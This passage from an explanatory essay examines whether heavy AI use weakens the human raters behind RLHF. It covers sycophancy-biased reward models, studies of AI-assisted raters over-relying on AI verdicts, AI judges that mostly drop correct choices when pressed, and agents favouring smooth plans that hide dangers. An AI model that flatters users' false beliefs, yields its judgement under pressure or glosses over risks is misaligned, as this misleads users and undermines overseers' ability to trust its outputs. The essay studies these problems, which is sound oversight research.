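The 38% threshold depends on the assumed numbers. If degraded raters saw a lead of −1 instead of −2, they would have to make up half the workforce to reverse the result. If they saw no difference between the answers, they could never reverse it. The threshold is lower when the answers are close. If careful raters chose the correct answer only 55% of the time, a degraded minority of about 12% would be enough to reverse the result.

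Wu found that close pairs matter in real reward models too. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the largest gaps in reward or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear-cut pairs left the reward signal mostly intact, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. The test is harsh, because no plausible group of raters would get every close pair wrong, but it suggests that the overall error rate can mislead a developer. Raters who still spot obviously bad answers but miss subtle faults would make relatively few mistakes, but would make them on the pairs where they do the most harm.

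### Rewards that favour agreement

If the traveller had written that she was sure the power bank belonged in her suitcase, the wrong answer would also have agreed with her. A rater might have favoured it because it sounded supportive or because they shared her mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this kind of bias makes a model more sycophantic.

Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, training changes the share of agreeing answers by

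$$\Pr_{\text{trained}}(A=1) - \Pr_{\text{start}}(A=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

The covariance is taken over the answers that the starting model would write. It is positive when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than the others, and training then makes agreement more common. Under weak optimisation pressure, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but under strong pressure it depends mostly on the answers with the highest rewards. The change is small if the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a slightly biased reward has little effect on a model that already gives consistent answers about the airline rules.

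To connect this to raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair contains one answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, the statistic takes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then averages:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

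If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has enough data and capacity, B is how much more reward agreement gets than correction, on average. In the power bank example, which has only one mixed pair, B is −1 with no degraded raters, −0.44 when a fifth are degraded and +0.30 when half are.

B can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time, using ten equally common answers, and otherwise always gives the same correction. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction by 55% to 45%. The tenth is absurd, and they reject it 98% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is about −0.21, so correction has the higher average reward, and training at β = 0.1 makes agreement very slightly rarer. But training at β = 4 raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 67%,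 because it nearly eliminates the absurd answer and makes the nine preferred ones more common. Reliably rejecting the worst agreeing answers therefore does less to prevent agreement as optimisation pressure increases.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for this tilt in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions with an added false belief, such as a wrong suggested answer, or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that accepted the mistake had a higher average reward.

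They also tested whether the tilt predicts how sycophancy changes when a developer uses the reward to pick the best of N answers. As N increased, the share of sycophantic picks rose on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others.

This is better evidence for premises 3 and 4 than an invented example, because these are real reward models. It doesn't show where the tilt came from. Shapira and colleagues attribute it to raters' preferences, but a reward model can also acquire a bias from limited data, and they didn't examine the people who supplied the labels. Nothing in the study suggests that those people had used AI heavily. The study also partly supports the other side, since on 60% to 70% of the prompts the reward was higher for correcting the user, and selecting for higher reward made the model more truthful.

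A developer who knows about a bias of this kind can try to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that applies only when the user's belief is false:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making agreement more common than in the starting model. In the power bank example with half the raters degraded, that λ is 0.30, which exactly cancels the wrong answer's lead. The share of wrong answers after training is then 20%, the same as before training and well below 46%. The penalty stops the bias from doing harm but can't supply the good judgement missing from the labels, so the share stays far above the 0.5% that careful raters would have produced.

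Shapira and colleagues didn't test this minimal penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal made models less sycophantic. To use it, a developer has to recognise during training that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. Agreement is often implicit, and the model may learn to exploit detection errors. The developer also has to know which bias to look for, since a penalty on agreement wouldn't stop a coding agent from writing plans that read smoothly because they leave out a danger.

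Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters, because they are likely to share any misconception in the prompt. They haven't tested this. If they are right, it would count against using thumbs-up buttons and accepted agent actions as feedback, since the person who made the request nearly always judges the result. Paid contractors, who mostly rate answers to other people's prompts, would be safer in this respect even if they were just as tired.

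### Conditions that raters share

Averaging works best when raters err independently. They might not if, for example, they hold the same beliefs about the system they are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming human raters to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. If long use of AI systems gave many people the same exaggerated idea of what those systems can do, their ratings might shift in the same direction.

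Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could have a similar effect. They propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading a lot of distressing material, come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once and put off practical advice. Suppose a fifth of labels come from such raters, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many labels the company collects. Its reward is then 0.12 higher than the other answer's, which at β = 4 would multiply the odds of a comforting answer by about 1.6.

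Shared conditions also make averaging less effective against random errors. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a company has 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Those raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. A company with a large workforce can therefore still get a noisy result, although the correlation doesn't create a bias.

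These numbers are all assumptions. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Most of the evidence it cites for strain among raters comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The paper also concerns stress, so even strong results would support Mitchell and colleagues only by analogy.

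Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional comfort should increase with the time they have spent on distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters could check this. The other four predictions are about the finished models. The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak on neutral questions. Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on those emotional prompts. Affected models should also offer more comfort relative to practical advice, and refuse less often when a request for support comes close to a safety limit.

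Their audit would give a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure the style of at least five answers to each. A pilot on three successive versions of one open model would test only whether the measurements are reliable and can tell the versions apart. The two researchers acknowledge that a difference between versions could have many causes, including a company's deliberate choice to make its model warmer.

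They also identify a weakness in the usual check on a reward model, which measures how well it predicts labels held back from training. If the same group of raters supplied both the training labels and the held-back labels, a reward model that has learned their shared bias will still look accurate. A controlled experiment could expose the bias by comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. A similar test of premise 3 would have to compare people's ratings with and without heavy AI use, on pairs of answers in which the fluent one is known to be wrong.

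## The view that AI help makes human raters better

Planted questions and filters work only while someone can tell which answer is right. That gets harder as models write longer programs and take on more specialised subjects. Even a rested, skilled and well-paid rater may miss a fault that would take a day to find. Researchers in scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight) want to give such raters an AI assistant. They expect a rater with a good assistant to judge better than the same rater alone, so AI use might improve the preference data that Mitchell and colleagues expect it to damage.

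This view disputes premise 1, that using AI weakens people's judgement of AI outputs. Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from people who have an AI assistant's help while they judge. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about how months of such help affect a person, which is much harder to determine.

### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

Suppose a rater has to compare the two answers about the power bank, the correct one (hand luggage) and the friendly one that recommends wrapping it and putting it in the hold. An assistant could offer a critique: "The second answer puts a lithium battery in the hold, which airlines forbid." With the problem pointed out, the rater only has to decide whether it is real and how much it matters. But a rater who has just confirmed one fault may not look for another that the assistant missed.

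The assistant might retrieve the airline's baggage page as evidence and quote the sentence on batteries. The rater still has to compare that sentence with each answer and draw a conclusion. The assistant chose what to show and may have left out the page that matters, but the rater can reach a different conclusion without seeing the assistant's.

The AI might suggest a verdict, such as "The first answer is better, 90% confident." The rater can check this only by doing the whole task, which is the work the verdict was meant to save. This kind of help leaves the least room for independent judgement, because accepting or ignoring the verdict is easier than checking it.

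### An AI critic for code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, done when GPT-4 was the company's best model. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and an answer and lists problems in the answer. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of the altered code. The team used those ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF, so CriticGPT also depended on human feedback.

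Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed code, spending around 50 minutes on each example. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors improved on CriticGPT's reviews by removing some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints.

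The team also took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed in faults that weren't there. It still suggests that contractors had rated many faulty answers flawless.

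These results are of limited use today, because GPT-4 is long outdated and the code snippets were short. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it improved. They warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but add new, systematic ones.

### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine forms of help for raters deciding whether a sentence from a Google chatbot's answer was accurate. The team had 1,918 such sentences, with reference labels from specially trained raters. Its AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

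The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using people's judgments for those 280 and the fact-checker's for the rest brought accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone.

The team then gave help to new groups of about 70 raters each. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided raters scored 67.3%. Only one form of help significantly improved the score, to 73.3%. It showed raters search results and selected quotations but hid the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. This raised scores on sentences where the hidden verdict was right and did not lower them where it was wrong.

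Raters relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict together with something that supported it. Those who saw the verdict, the reasoning and the evidence reached 86% accuracy where the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on sentences the fact-checker got wrong, but the drop was small and may have been due to chance. The tutorial told raters that the fact-checker made mistakes, and the box on the screen repeated this. A bonus worth an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy didn't reduce the overreliance either.

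Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters two opposing cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This caused no overreliance but didn't help either, perhaps because raters ignored so much text.

When people with quotations decided the hard sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this, because the team had opened that round to people from earlier rounds. In a later round with practised raters, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. The fullest display now lowered practised raters' accuracy on the hard sentences, from 74.1% when they worked alone to 70.0% when they saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. A company that gave everyone the same assistant could therefore help its novices but make its best raters less accurate.

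### Corrections that disappear

Fact-checking suits an assistant that can search the web, but two studies from 2026 cover a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave raters help on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had low confidence. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

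The other study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, many of them oversight tasks such as spotting a model's lies or an unsafe step in an agent's plan. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Others worked through a list of subtasks in which Google's Gemini had filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human judgement.

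The table shows how much each form of help changed raters' accuracy, in percentage points, depending on whether the AI was right.

| Study | What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two candidate answers | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three candidate answers | +7.3 | −16.1 |
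| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, mostly with answers filled in | +11.5 | −14.4 |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the losses in the last two rows. Raters with Sonnet's candidates scored 61.7%, compared with 62.5% for unaided raters. Sonnet alone would get about 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. Unaided raters got about 127 of those right, while raters with its candidates got about 71 right. The aided raters made up most of the difference by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right, which adds little for a developer who already has Sonnet's answers. Human judgement is worth paying for because it can correct the model's errors, and the help removed almost half of those corrections.

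Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters couldn't simply defer to its top answer. But when that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about conversations. Since they didn't know which answer Sonnet ranked first, they must have found the same wrong answers convincing for some other reason, perhaps because of the rationales.

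The result closest to Hanna's work with her coding agent comes from raters judging whether detailed plans for an agent's actions were safe. Raters without AI help judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Both kinds of help made raters more willing to approve a plan.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the losses, because the study wasn't a controlled experiment. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the benchmarked models had, so some of their advice may have been unusually bad. Xu and colleagues found no loss where the AI was wrong, but they used few questions and chose ones on which the model was unsure, so its mistakes may have been less persuasive.

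### Suggestions in tasks without a right answer

Preference data often concern tone, taste or interpretation, where no reference label can show that a rater failed to make a correction. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied one such task with 410 crowdworkers. They tagged quotations from community conversations, most of them about the COVID-19 pandemic, with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups also saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested.

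Without seeing GPT-4's suggested tags, the majority chose 40% of them. When the page showed the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. Telling people that the tags came from an AI didn't discourage them from choosing the tags. The tag for people who had based their decision about vaccination on data went from 4 quotations to 19, so a researcher using the assisted labels would have reported that this motive was common, although it was rare in the unassisted labels.

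Workers took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quotation instead of 54, but that may be because they also had to answer a question about the suggestions' quality. They became more confident in their answers, and they failed simple checks of understanding about as often with the suggestions as without them, so they hadn't stopped reading.

GPT-4's tags may have been better, and the workers may have been right to adopt them, but the usual quality checks can't settle this. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's tags without help and 38% when the page highlighted the tags in advance. A company that tests raters by comparing them with one another would record this as greater reliability. GPT-4 also appeared to improve, although its tags were the same in both cases. Schroeder and colleagues measured its average F1 score, which is 1 when a model's tags match the human ones perfectly,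 as 0.47 against labels from workers without help and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

This matters for premise 3 as well as premise 1. Workers whose opinions had varied moved towards the opinions of one model, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn the first model's leanings along with the workers' own.

### AI help in building a reward model

Some developers already let their raters use language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI, a Chinese company, curated 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million to train a family of reward models. Its annotators may consult search engines and language models, including the most capable general ones, but may not leave the whole judgement to a model. They must search the web when a comparison depends on facts, and they instruct a language model to run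 the code when it depends on whether code works. They also see a language model's notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs. The company still calls the result human annotation because a person makes the final decision.

These human-checked comparisons guide a much larger amount of AI labelling. The team trains a reward model on AI labels, tests it on the human ones, and looks for new comparisons that resemble those it got wrong. It then shows language models similar human-checked examples and has them label the new comparisons. After eight rounds, the team uses reward models and language models, without people, to choose which of the remaining millions of comparisons to keep, flip or discard.

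To see what each part contributed, the team ran smaller experiments on the first round and scored the resulting reward models on public benchmarks. Filtering the data with language models alone added 0.1 points, while adding human annotation brought the gain over the starting model to 2.3 points. A separate experiment had the same annotators work in three ways. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had the language model's notes, and by 3.2, from 71.0 to 74.2, when they had the full set of tools.

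This is the best result for the optimistic view, since neither the AI nor the unaided annotators achieved much alone. Unlike the other studies, it also measures the effect on the reward model itself. The 0.4 points may not reflect a real effect, however, because the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone re-annotated them. The 3.2 points are harder to dismiss, but they combine the effects of web searches, running code and a chatbot's opinion. Most of that gain could have come from web pages and program output, which give annotators evidence, the kind of help that worked best for Jain and colleagues. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't separate the tools' effects or report how often annotators went along with a language model that was wrong. Their rules also cover only permitted help, not contractors who secretly paste tasks into a chatbot.

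### Mistakes that the assistant shares

Suppose the chatbot recommended packing the power bank in the hold because its training data contained outdated rules. An assistant built from the same model would probably rely on the same rules, so it would not flag the wrong answer and might mark the correct one as a mistake.

Let s be the share of the chatbot's errors that the assistant also believes. A rater rejects a wrong answer with probability a if the assistant objects to it and b if the assistant approves of it. The chance that the rater catches an error is then

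$$P(\text{caught}) = (1-s)\,a + s\,b$$

In an invented example, a rater working alone catches 40% of a chatbot's errors. With an assistant, the rater catches 90% of the errors that the assistant doesn't share, but only 20% of those it does, because the assistant's approval is reassuring. If the assistant shares half of the chatbot's errors, the rater catches 55% overall, so the help is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the assistant shares more than about 71% of the errors. If the assistant shares all of them, the rater catches only 20%, half as many as without help. Even a rater who is never swayed by bad advice would then catch 40%, the same as alone, because an assistant can only help correct mistakes that it doesn't share.

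People seem to share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model does. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 if two judges fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same items. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, although different companies make them, and 0.41 between unaided people and the models. Using an assistant from a rival company would therefore only partly solve the problem of shared mistakes.

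Models that start from the same trained network, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT did, don't necessarily share every error. CriticGPT found faults in ChatGPT's answers because its developers had trained it to look for them. But a person had inserted or already caught the bugs in the main tests, so those tests couldn't include a mistake that ChatGPT, CriticGPT and the contractors all missed. Such mistakes are the ones that would pass into the training data. Retrieved evidence has an advantage here, since a source such as an airline's current rules can contradict both models.

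### Accuracy today and skill later

AI help can make ratings more accurate now and still do harm in two ways. It can make raters less independent, so that they miss the assistant's errors, and it can leave them less able to judge without help later. McAleese and colleagues measured only the quality of people's work with help, although their contractors showed some independence by deleting some of the AI's comments. Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured only the reward models' benchmark scores. The three studies in the table also measured independence, by separating items the AI got right from those it got wrong. Schroeder and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model, but could not tell whether they should have.

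None of these studies tested whether people who had worked with an assistant later judged less well without one than people who hadn't. Jain and colleagues came closest when they retested raters without help in a later round. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so the pool as a whole improved over a period that included AI help. But the pool mixed people who had practised with an assistant and people who had practised alone, and some had done other teams' fact-checking tasks in between. Those who had help could have improved less than the rest, and the result offers little evidence about lasting skill loss in people who use AI every day.

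Shi and colleagues suggest testing a format in which raters commit to a judgement before they see any advice. They propose it as a way to preserve corrections, but it would also give a developer a record of each rater's unaided judgement over time. If the first answers got worse while the final ones stayed accurate, the developer would know that the assistant's advice was hiding a decline in the raters' own judgement.

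## The view that human ratings no longer carry the weight

A developer that no longer depended on human raters wouldn't need to track their judgement. Some people who train models might say that the field has roughly reached this point, and that Mitchell and colleagues are worrying about the methods of 2022. AI models and automatic checks now do much of the judging that contractors used to do, and they don't get tired. This is an objection to premise 2, that the people whose judgement has weakened supply the ratings developers train on.

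In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert describes how AI feedback went from a disputed idea to the default. It became practical with models as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones were too unreliable for supervision. He estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Many new teams skip human data for this reason.

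In the simplest version, a model reads a prompt and two answers and picks one, as a contractor would. The developer can give this AI judge written principles to apply, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook, describes rubrics, which are marking schemes for particular tasks, as an extension of the same idea. For the question about the power bank, an expert might award five points for telling the traveller to put it in her hand luggage, two for mentioning airlines' limits on battery size, and one for keeping the answer short. A model then scores each answer on each item.

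Some recent training uses hints instead of comparing answers. Lambert gives the example of Composer 2.5, a version of Cursor's coding agent. A judge model checks the agent's work against a list of common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint at that point, and training moves the agent towards what it would have done with the hint. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

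### What developers disclose

Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant that behaves according to Claude's constitution, a written statement of values.

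Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. Training may also use feedback from users' thumbs buttons and data from employees' use of unreleased models. The summary lists AI-generated data too, but doesn't break down the preference data into human and AI labels.

OpenAI, Meta and Skywork AI also reported training on human judgements in 2025. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. According to his lecture, leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which would give them a reason not to publish that balance.

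The share of labels that people supply may not show how much a system depends on them. Lambert reports that early studies claimed AI feedback could fully replace human labels, especially for chat, while later ones with broader tests got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. A company that got only 5% of its labels from people could still be quite exposed to their mistakes, because those labels would mostly be for close pairs, and reversed labels on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in Wu's experiments.

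### Where a check can replace a rater

Mathematics is the easiest case. If a problem has a known answer, the developer can store a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, without asking anyone which is better. Lambert describes a similar method for instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer generates one poem with the rule in the prompt and another without it, then stores the first as the better response to the full request. The program can check whether the poem follows the rule, but not whether it is good.

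Code is easier to check than the poem but harder than the arithmetic. A unit test runs a piece of a program and checks the result, so an agent rewarded for passing tests can't earn that reward with a confident summary. This is an advantage over Hanna's late-afternoon clicks. But a test covers only what its author thought of. The plan to merge the shop's customer tables would pass every test if nobody had written one for partial refunds. Hanna could have written that test in January but not in June, so her loss of skill would lead to a missing test instead of a careless approval.

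People can also trust their tests too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed code was correct because it passed its unit tests. Training with verifiable rewards applies the same assumption automatically, many thousands of times.

No comparable check exists for much of what people ask of a chatbot. Lambert's examples include judging which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. If a woman asks whether to confront a colleague who takes credit for her work, a program can check the reply's length and spelling, and a rubric can require it to mention the risks, but whether the advice suits her situation is still a matter of judgement.

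Evaluating an agent's plan often takes both automatic checks and human judgment. A program can confirm that the agent made a backup before it deleted a table, and a company can forbid some actions. It is much harder to write a test for whether the merger was a good idea, since that depends on what the shop will need next year. The harm that Mitchell and colleagues describe is most plausible for decisions of this kind, and verifiable rewards help least with them.

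### Human judgement behind the AI judge

An AI judge may learn what a good answer looks like partly from human ratings, but those ratings don't necessarily come from people weakened by AI use. A judge trained only on ratings from 2022 would have the ordinary biases of those raters, but it couldn't reflect the fatigue of people who supervised agents in 2026. A company that never updated this judge would be protected from any later decline in human raters. Each time the company retrained the judge on new ratings, that protection would weaken.

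AI judges also have biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI judges favoured longer answers, the answer shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. If heavy AI use makes raters favour fluent answers, their labels become more biased than the rule assumes. But replacing these raters with an AI judge that favours long answers would introduce a different systematic error.

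Principles and rubrics depend on the judgement of whoever writes them. Suppose the person who wrote the power bank rubric believes the outdated advice to wrap a power bank and put it in the hold. The judge will then give full marks to every answer that repeats this advice, whereas a rater with the same belief would have mislabelled only the pairs they saw. But three experts can check a rubric once before the company uses it, and nobody could afford three experts for every comparison. Broad principles are harder to check, because the result of a principle such as "prefer the more helpful answer" depends on what the judge has learned to treat as helpful.

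### AI judges under pressure

An AI judge would be most useful as a check on weakened raters if it could disagree with them and keep to its view. Wu tested something close to this with fifteen models from eight companies. Each model read pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset, chose the better one and usually explained why. In one condition, the next message calmly thanked the model for choosing the answer it had rejected. In another, the message correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and told the model to reconsider.

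Most models caught the calm false statement. Nine of the fifteen accepted it in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Explicit pressure was far more effective. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. (Wu left out the other two because a coding error had combined the false statement with the pressure.)

The models that caught the false statement weren't always recalling a considered judgement. When Wu had them give a choice without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. The acceptance rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, apparently because it had relied on its own written reasons to detect the mismatch. Six models did almost perfectly with or without an explanation.

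Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70% of pairs, and a person then argues for the other answer every time. If the judge switches 91% of the time, whether or not it was right, its final verdict will be correct in only about 34% of pairs. But a developer usually asks for one verdict per pair and doesn't argue with it, so 91.4% isn't the error rate of AI feedback. The models in the test, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Some of the switches on close pairs may have been reasonable, too.

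The result matters more if people discuss verdicts with the judge. If Hanna says she thinks the smooth plan is better, a judge like most of these would probably agree with her. The company would then have two approvals on file, but the second would only repeat Hanna's.

### Choosing and correcting a judge

A company also has to choose an AI judge, usually by checking how often each candidate agrees with people. A small set of human labels therefore has a great deal of influence.

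Suppose a company tests two AI judges on 200 pairs of agent plans. In 60 pairs, one plan states a danger openly and the other glosses over it. Judge A always picks the candid plan, and judge B always picks the other. On the remaining 140 pairs, each judge matches the human label 110 times. If careful people label the set and choose the candid plan in 48 of the 60 pairs, judge A agrees with them on 79% of all pairs and judge B on 61%. If tired people label it and choose the candid plan in only 18, judge A scores 64% and judge B 76%. The company would then pick judge B, which may apply the tired people's preference to a million pairs they never saw.

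The set's small size is also the best argument for the optimists. A company can have rested experts label 200 or 500 pairs without AI help and argue over the difficult ones. At $200 a label, 500 labels would cost $100,000, as much as 100,000 ordinary labels at the bottom of Lambert's range. Labeling this way would deal with fatigue and probably with much of the overreliance on AI, but it wouldn't help if the experts had lost the skill.

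Xia and colleagues offer a way to use a small human sample to correct the judge's labels. One version of their method, debiased direct preference optimisation, changes the loss in ordinary DPO. The AI judge labels a large set of comparisons, and both the judge and people label a small set. The corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}} - \left(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

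The bracket measures how much the loss on the small set changes when AI labels replace human ones. Subtracting it removes the judge's estimated bias from the large set. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the method also reweights the small set to resemble the large one. A second version applies the same idea to the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula.

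Suppose the judge prefers the smooth plan in 60% of pairs in both sets, while careful people prefer it in 35% of pairs in the small set. The correction subtracts 25 points and brings the large set to 35%. If the people are tired and prefer the smooth plan in 70% of those pairs, the correction instead adds 10 points and brings the large set to 70%, which is worse than the judge's uncorrected 60%.

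This follows from the formula, in which the two AI terms cancel on average. The method's target therefore depends only on the human labels. The AI labels only make the estimate less noisy, though they can reduce the noise a lot. In the bound Xia and colleagues derive, the error from the human sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which people and the judge disagree. With 10% disagreement, 1,000 human labels reduce this error about as much as 10,000 would without the judge. But if the judge and the people both favour smooth plans, they will rarely disagree, and the method will correct almost nothing.

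Xia and colleagues treat the human labels as accurate, and their experiments don't test what happens when those labels are wrong. In the main experiments, they flipped 40% of labels at random to imitate a flawed AI judge, then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. On a summarising task, the corrected method's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO and 80.4% for training on the original labels throughout. The gain over ordinary DPO is large, but random flips test how the method handles noise more than how it handles bias.

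The correction also helped in tests with two real AI judges, one of which stood in for the human. A 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family supplied the "human" labels in one test and, in another, the flawed AI labels that needed correcting. The method can't determine which source deserves to be the standard, so the developer has to decide.

### The decision to release

Companies also use human judgement to decide whether a finished model is good enough. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic draws on automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people, and assessments by outside experts. It used only automated tests for Opus 5's chemical and biological risks, because it considered an earlier model more capable in that area. Some of those tests still relied on human scores for comparison. In one virology test, Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts'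 average of 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59.

Those tests are designed to find dangerous abilities, not plans that please tired users. A company that wants to know whether people like its agent will probably ask them or count their approvals, as OpenAI counted thumbs for GPT-4o. Suppose Cursor or a competitor trained two versions of an agent entirely on unit tests and AI feedback, and that 90% of the first version's plans were smooth and 10% of the second's. If users approved plans at the same rates as Hanna and her peers late on a March afternoon, they would approve 92.5% of the first version's plans and 72.5% of the second's. If the company released the more popular version, it would select for smooth plans even though neither version was trained on human ratings.

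Mitchell and colleagues object that the move to AI feedback and self-distillation also gives alert people less chance to correct mistakes. Wu mentions a mistake that people did correct, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. It came to light only when someone inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

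## Does using AI weaken the judgement that rating requires?

Whoever found the scoring bug in UltraFeedback had to read the data closely enough to notice something was wrong. If premise 1 is true, heavy AI use makes people less able to do that. Researchers have looked for this kind of decline in doctors, programmers, people solving puzzles and people approving an agent's commands. None of these people were comparing two answers for a developer, so each result's relevance depends on how closely the task resembles rating.

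### Skill without the machine

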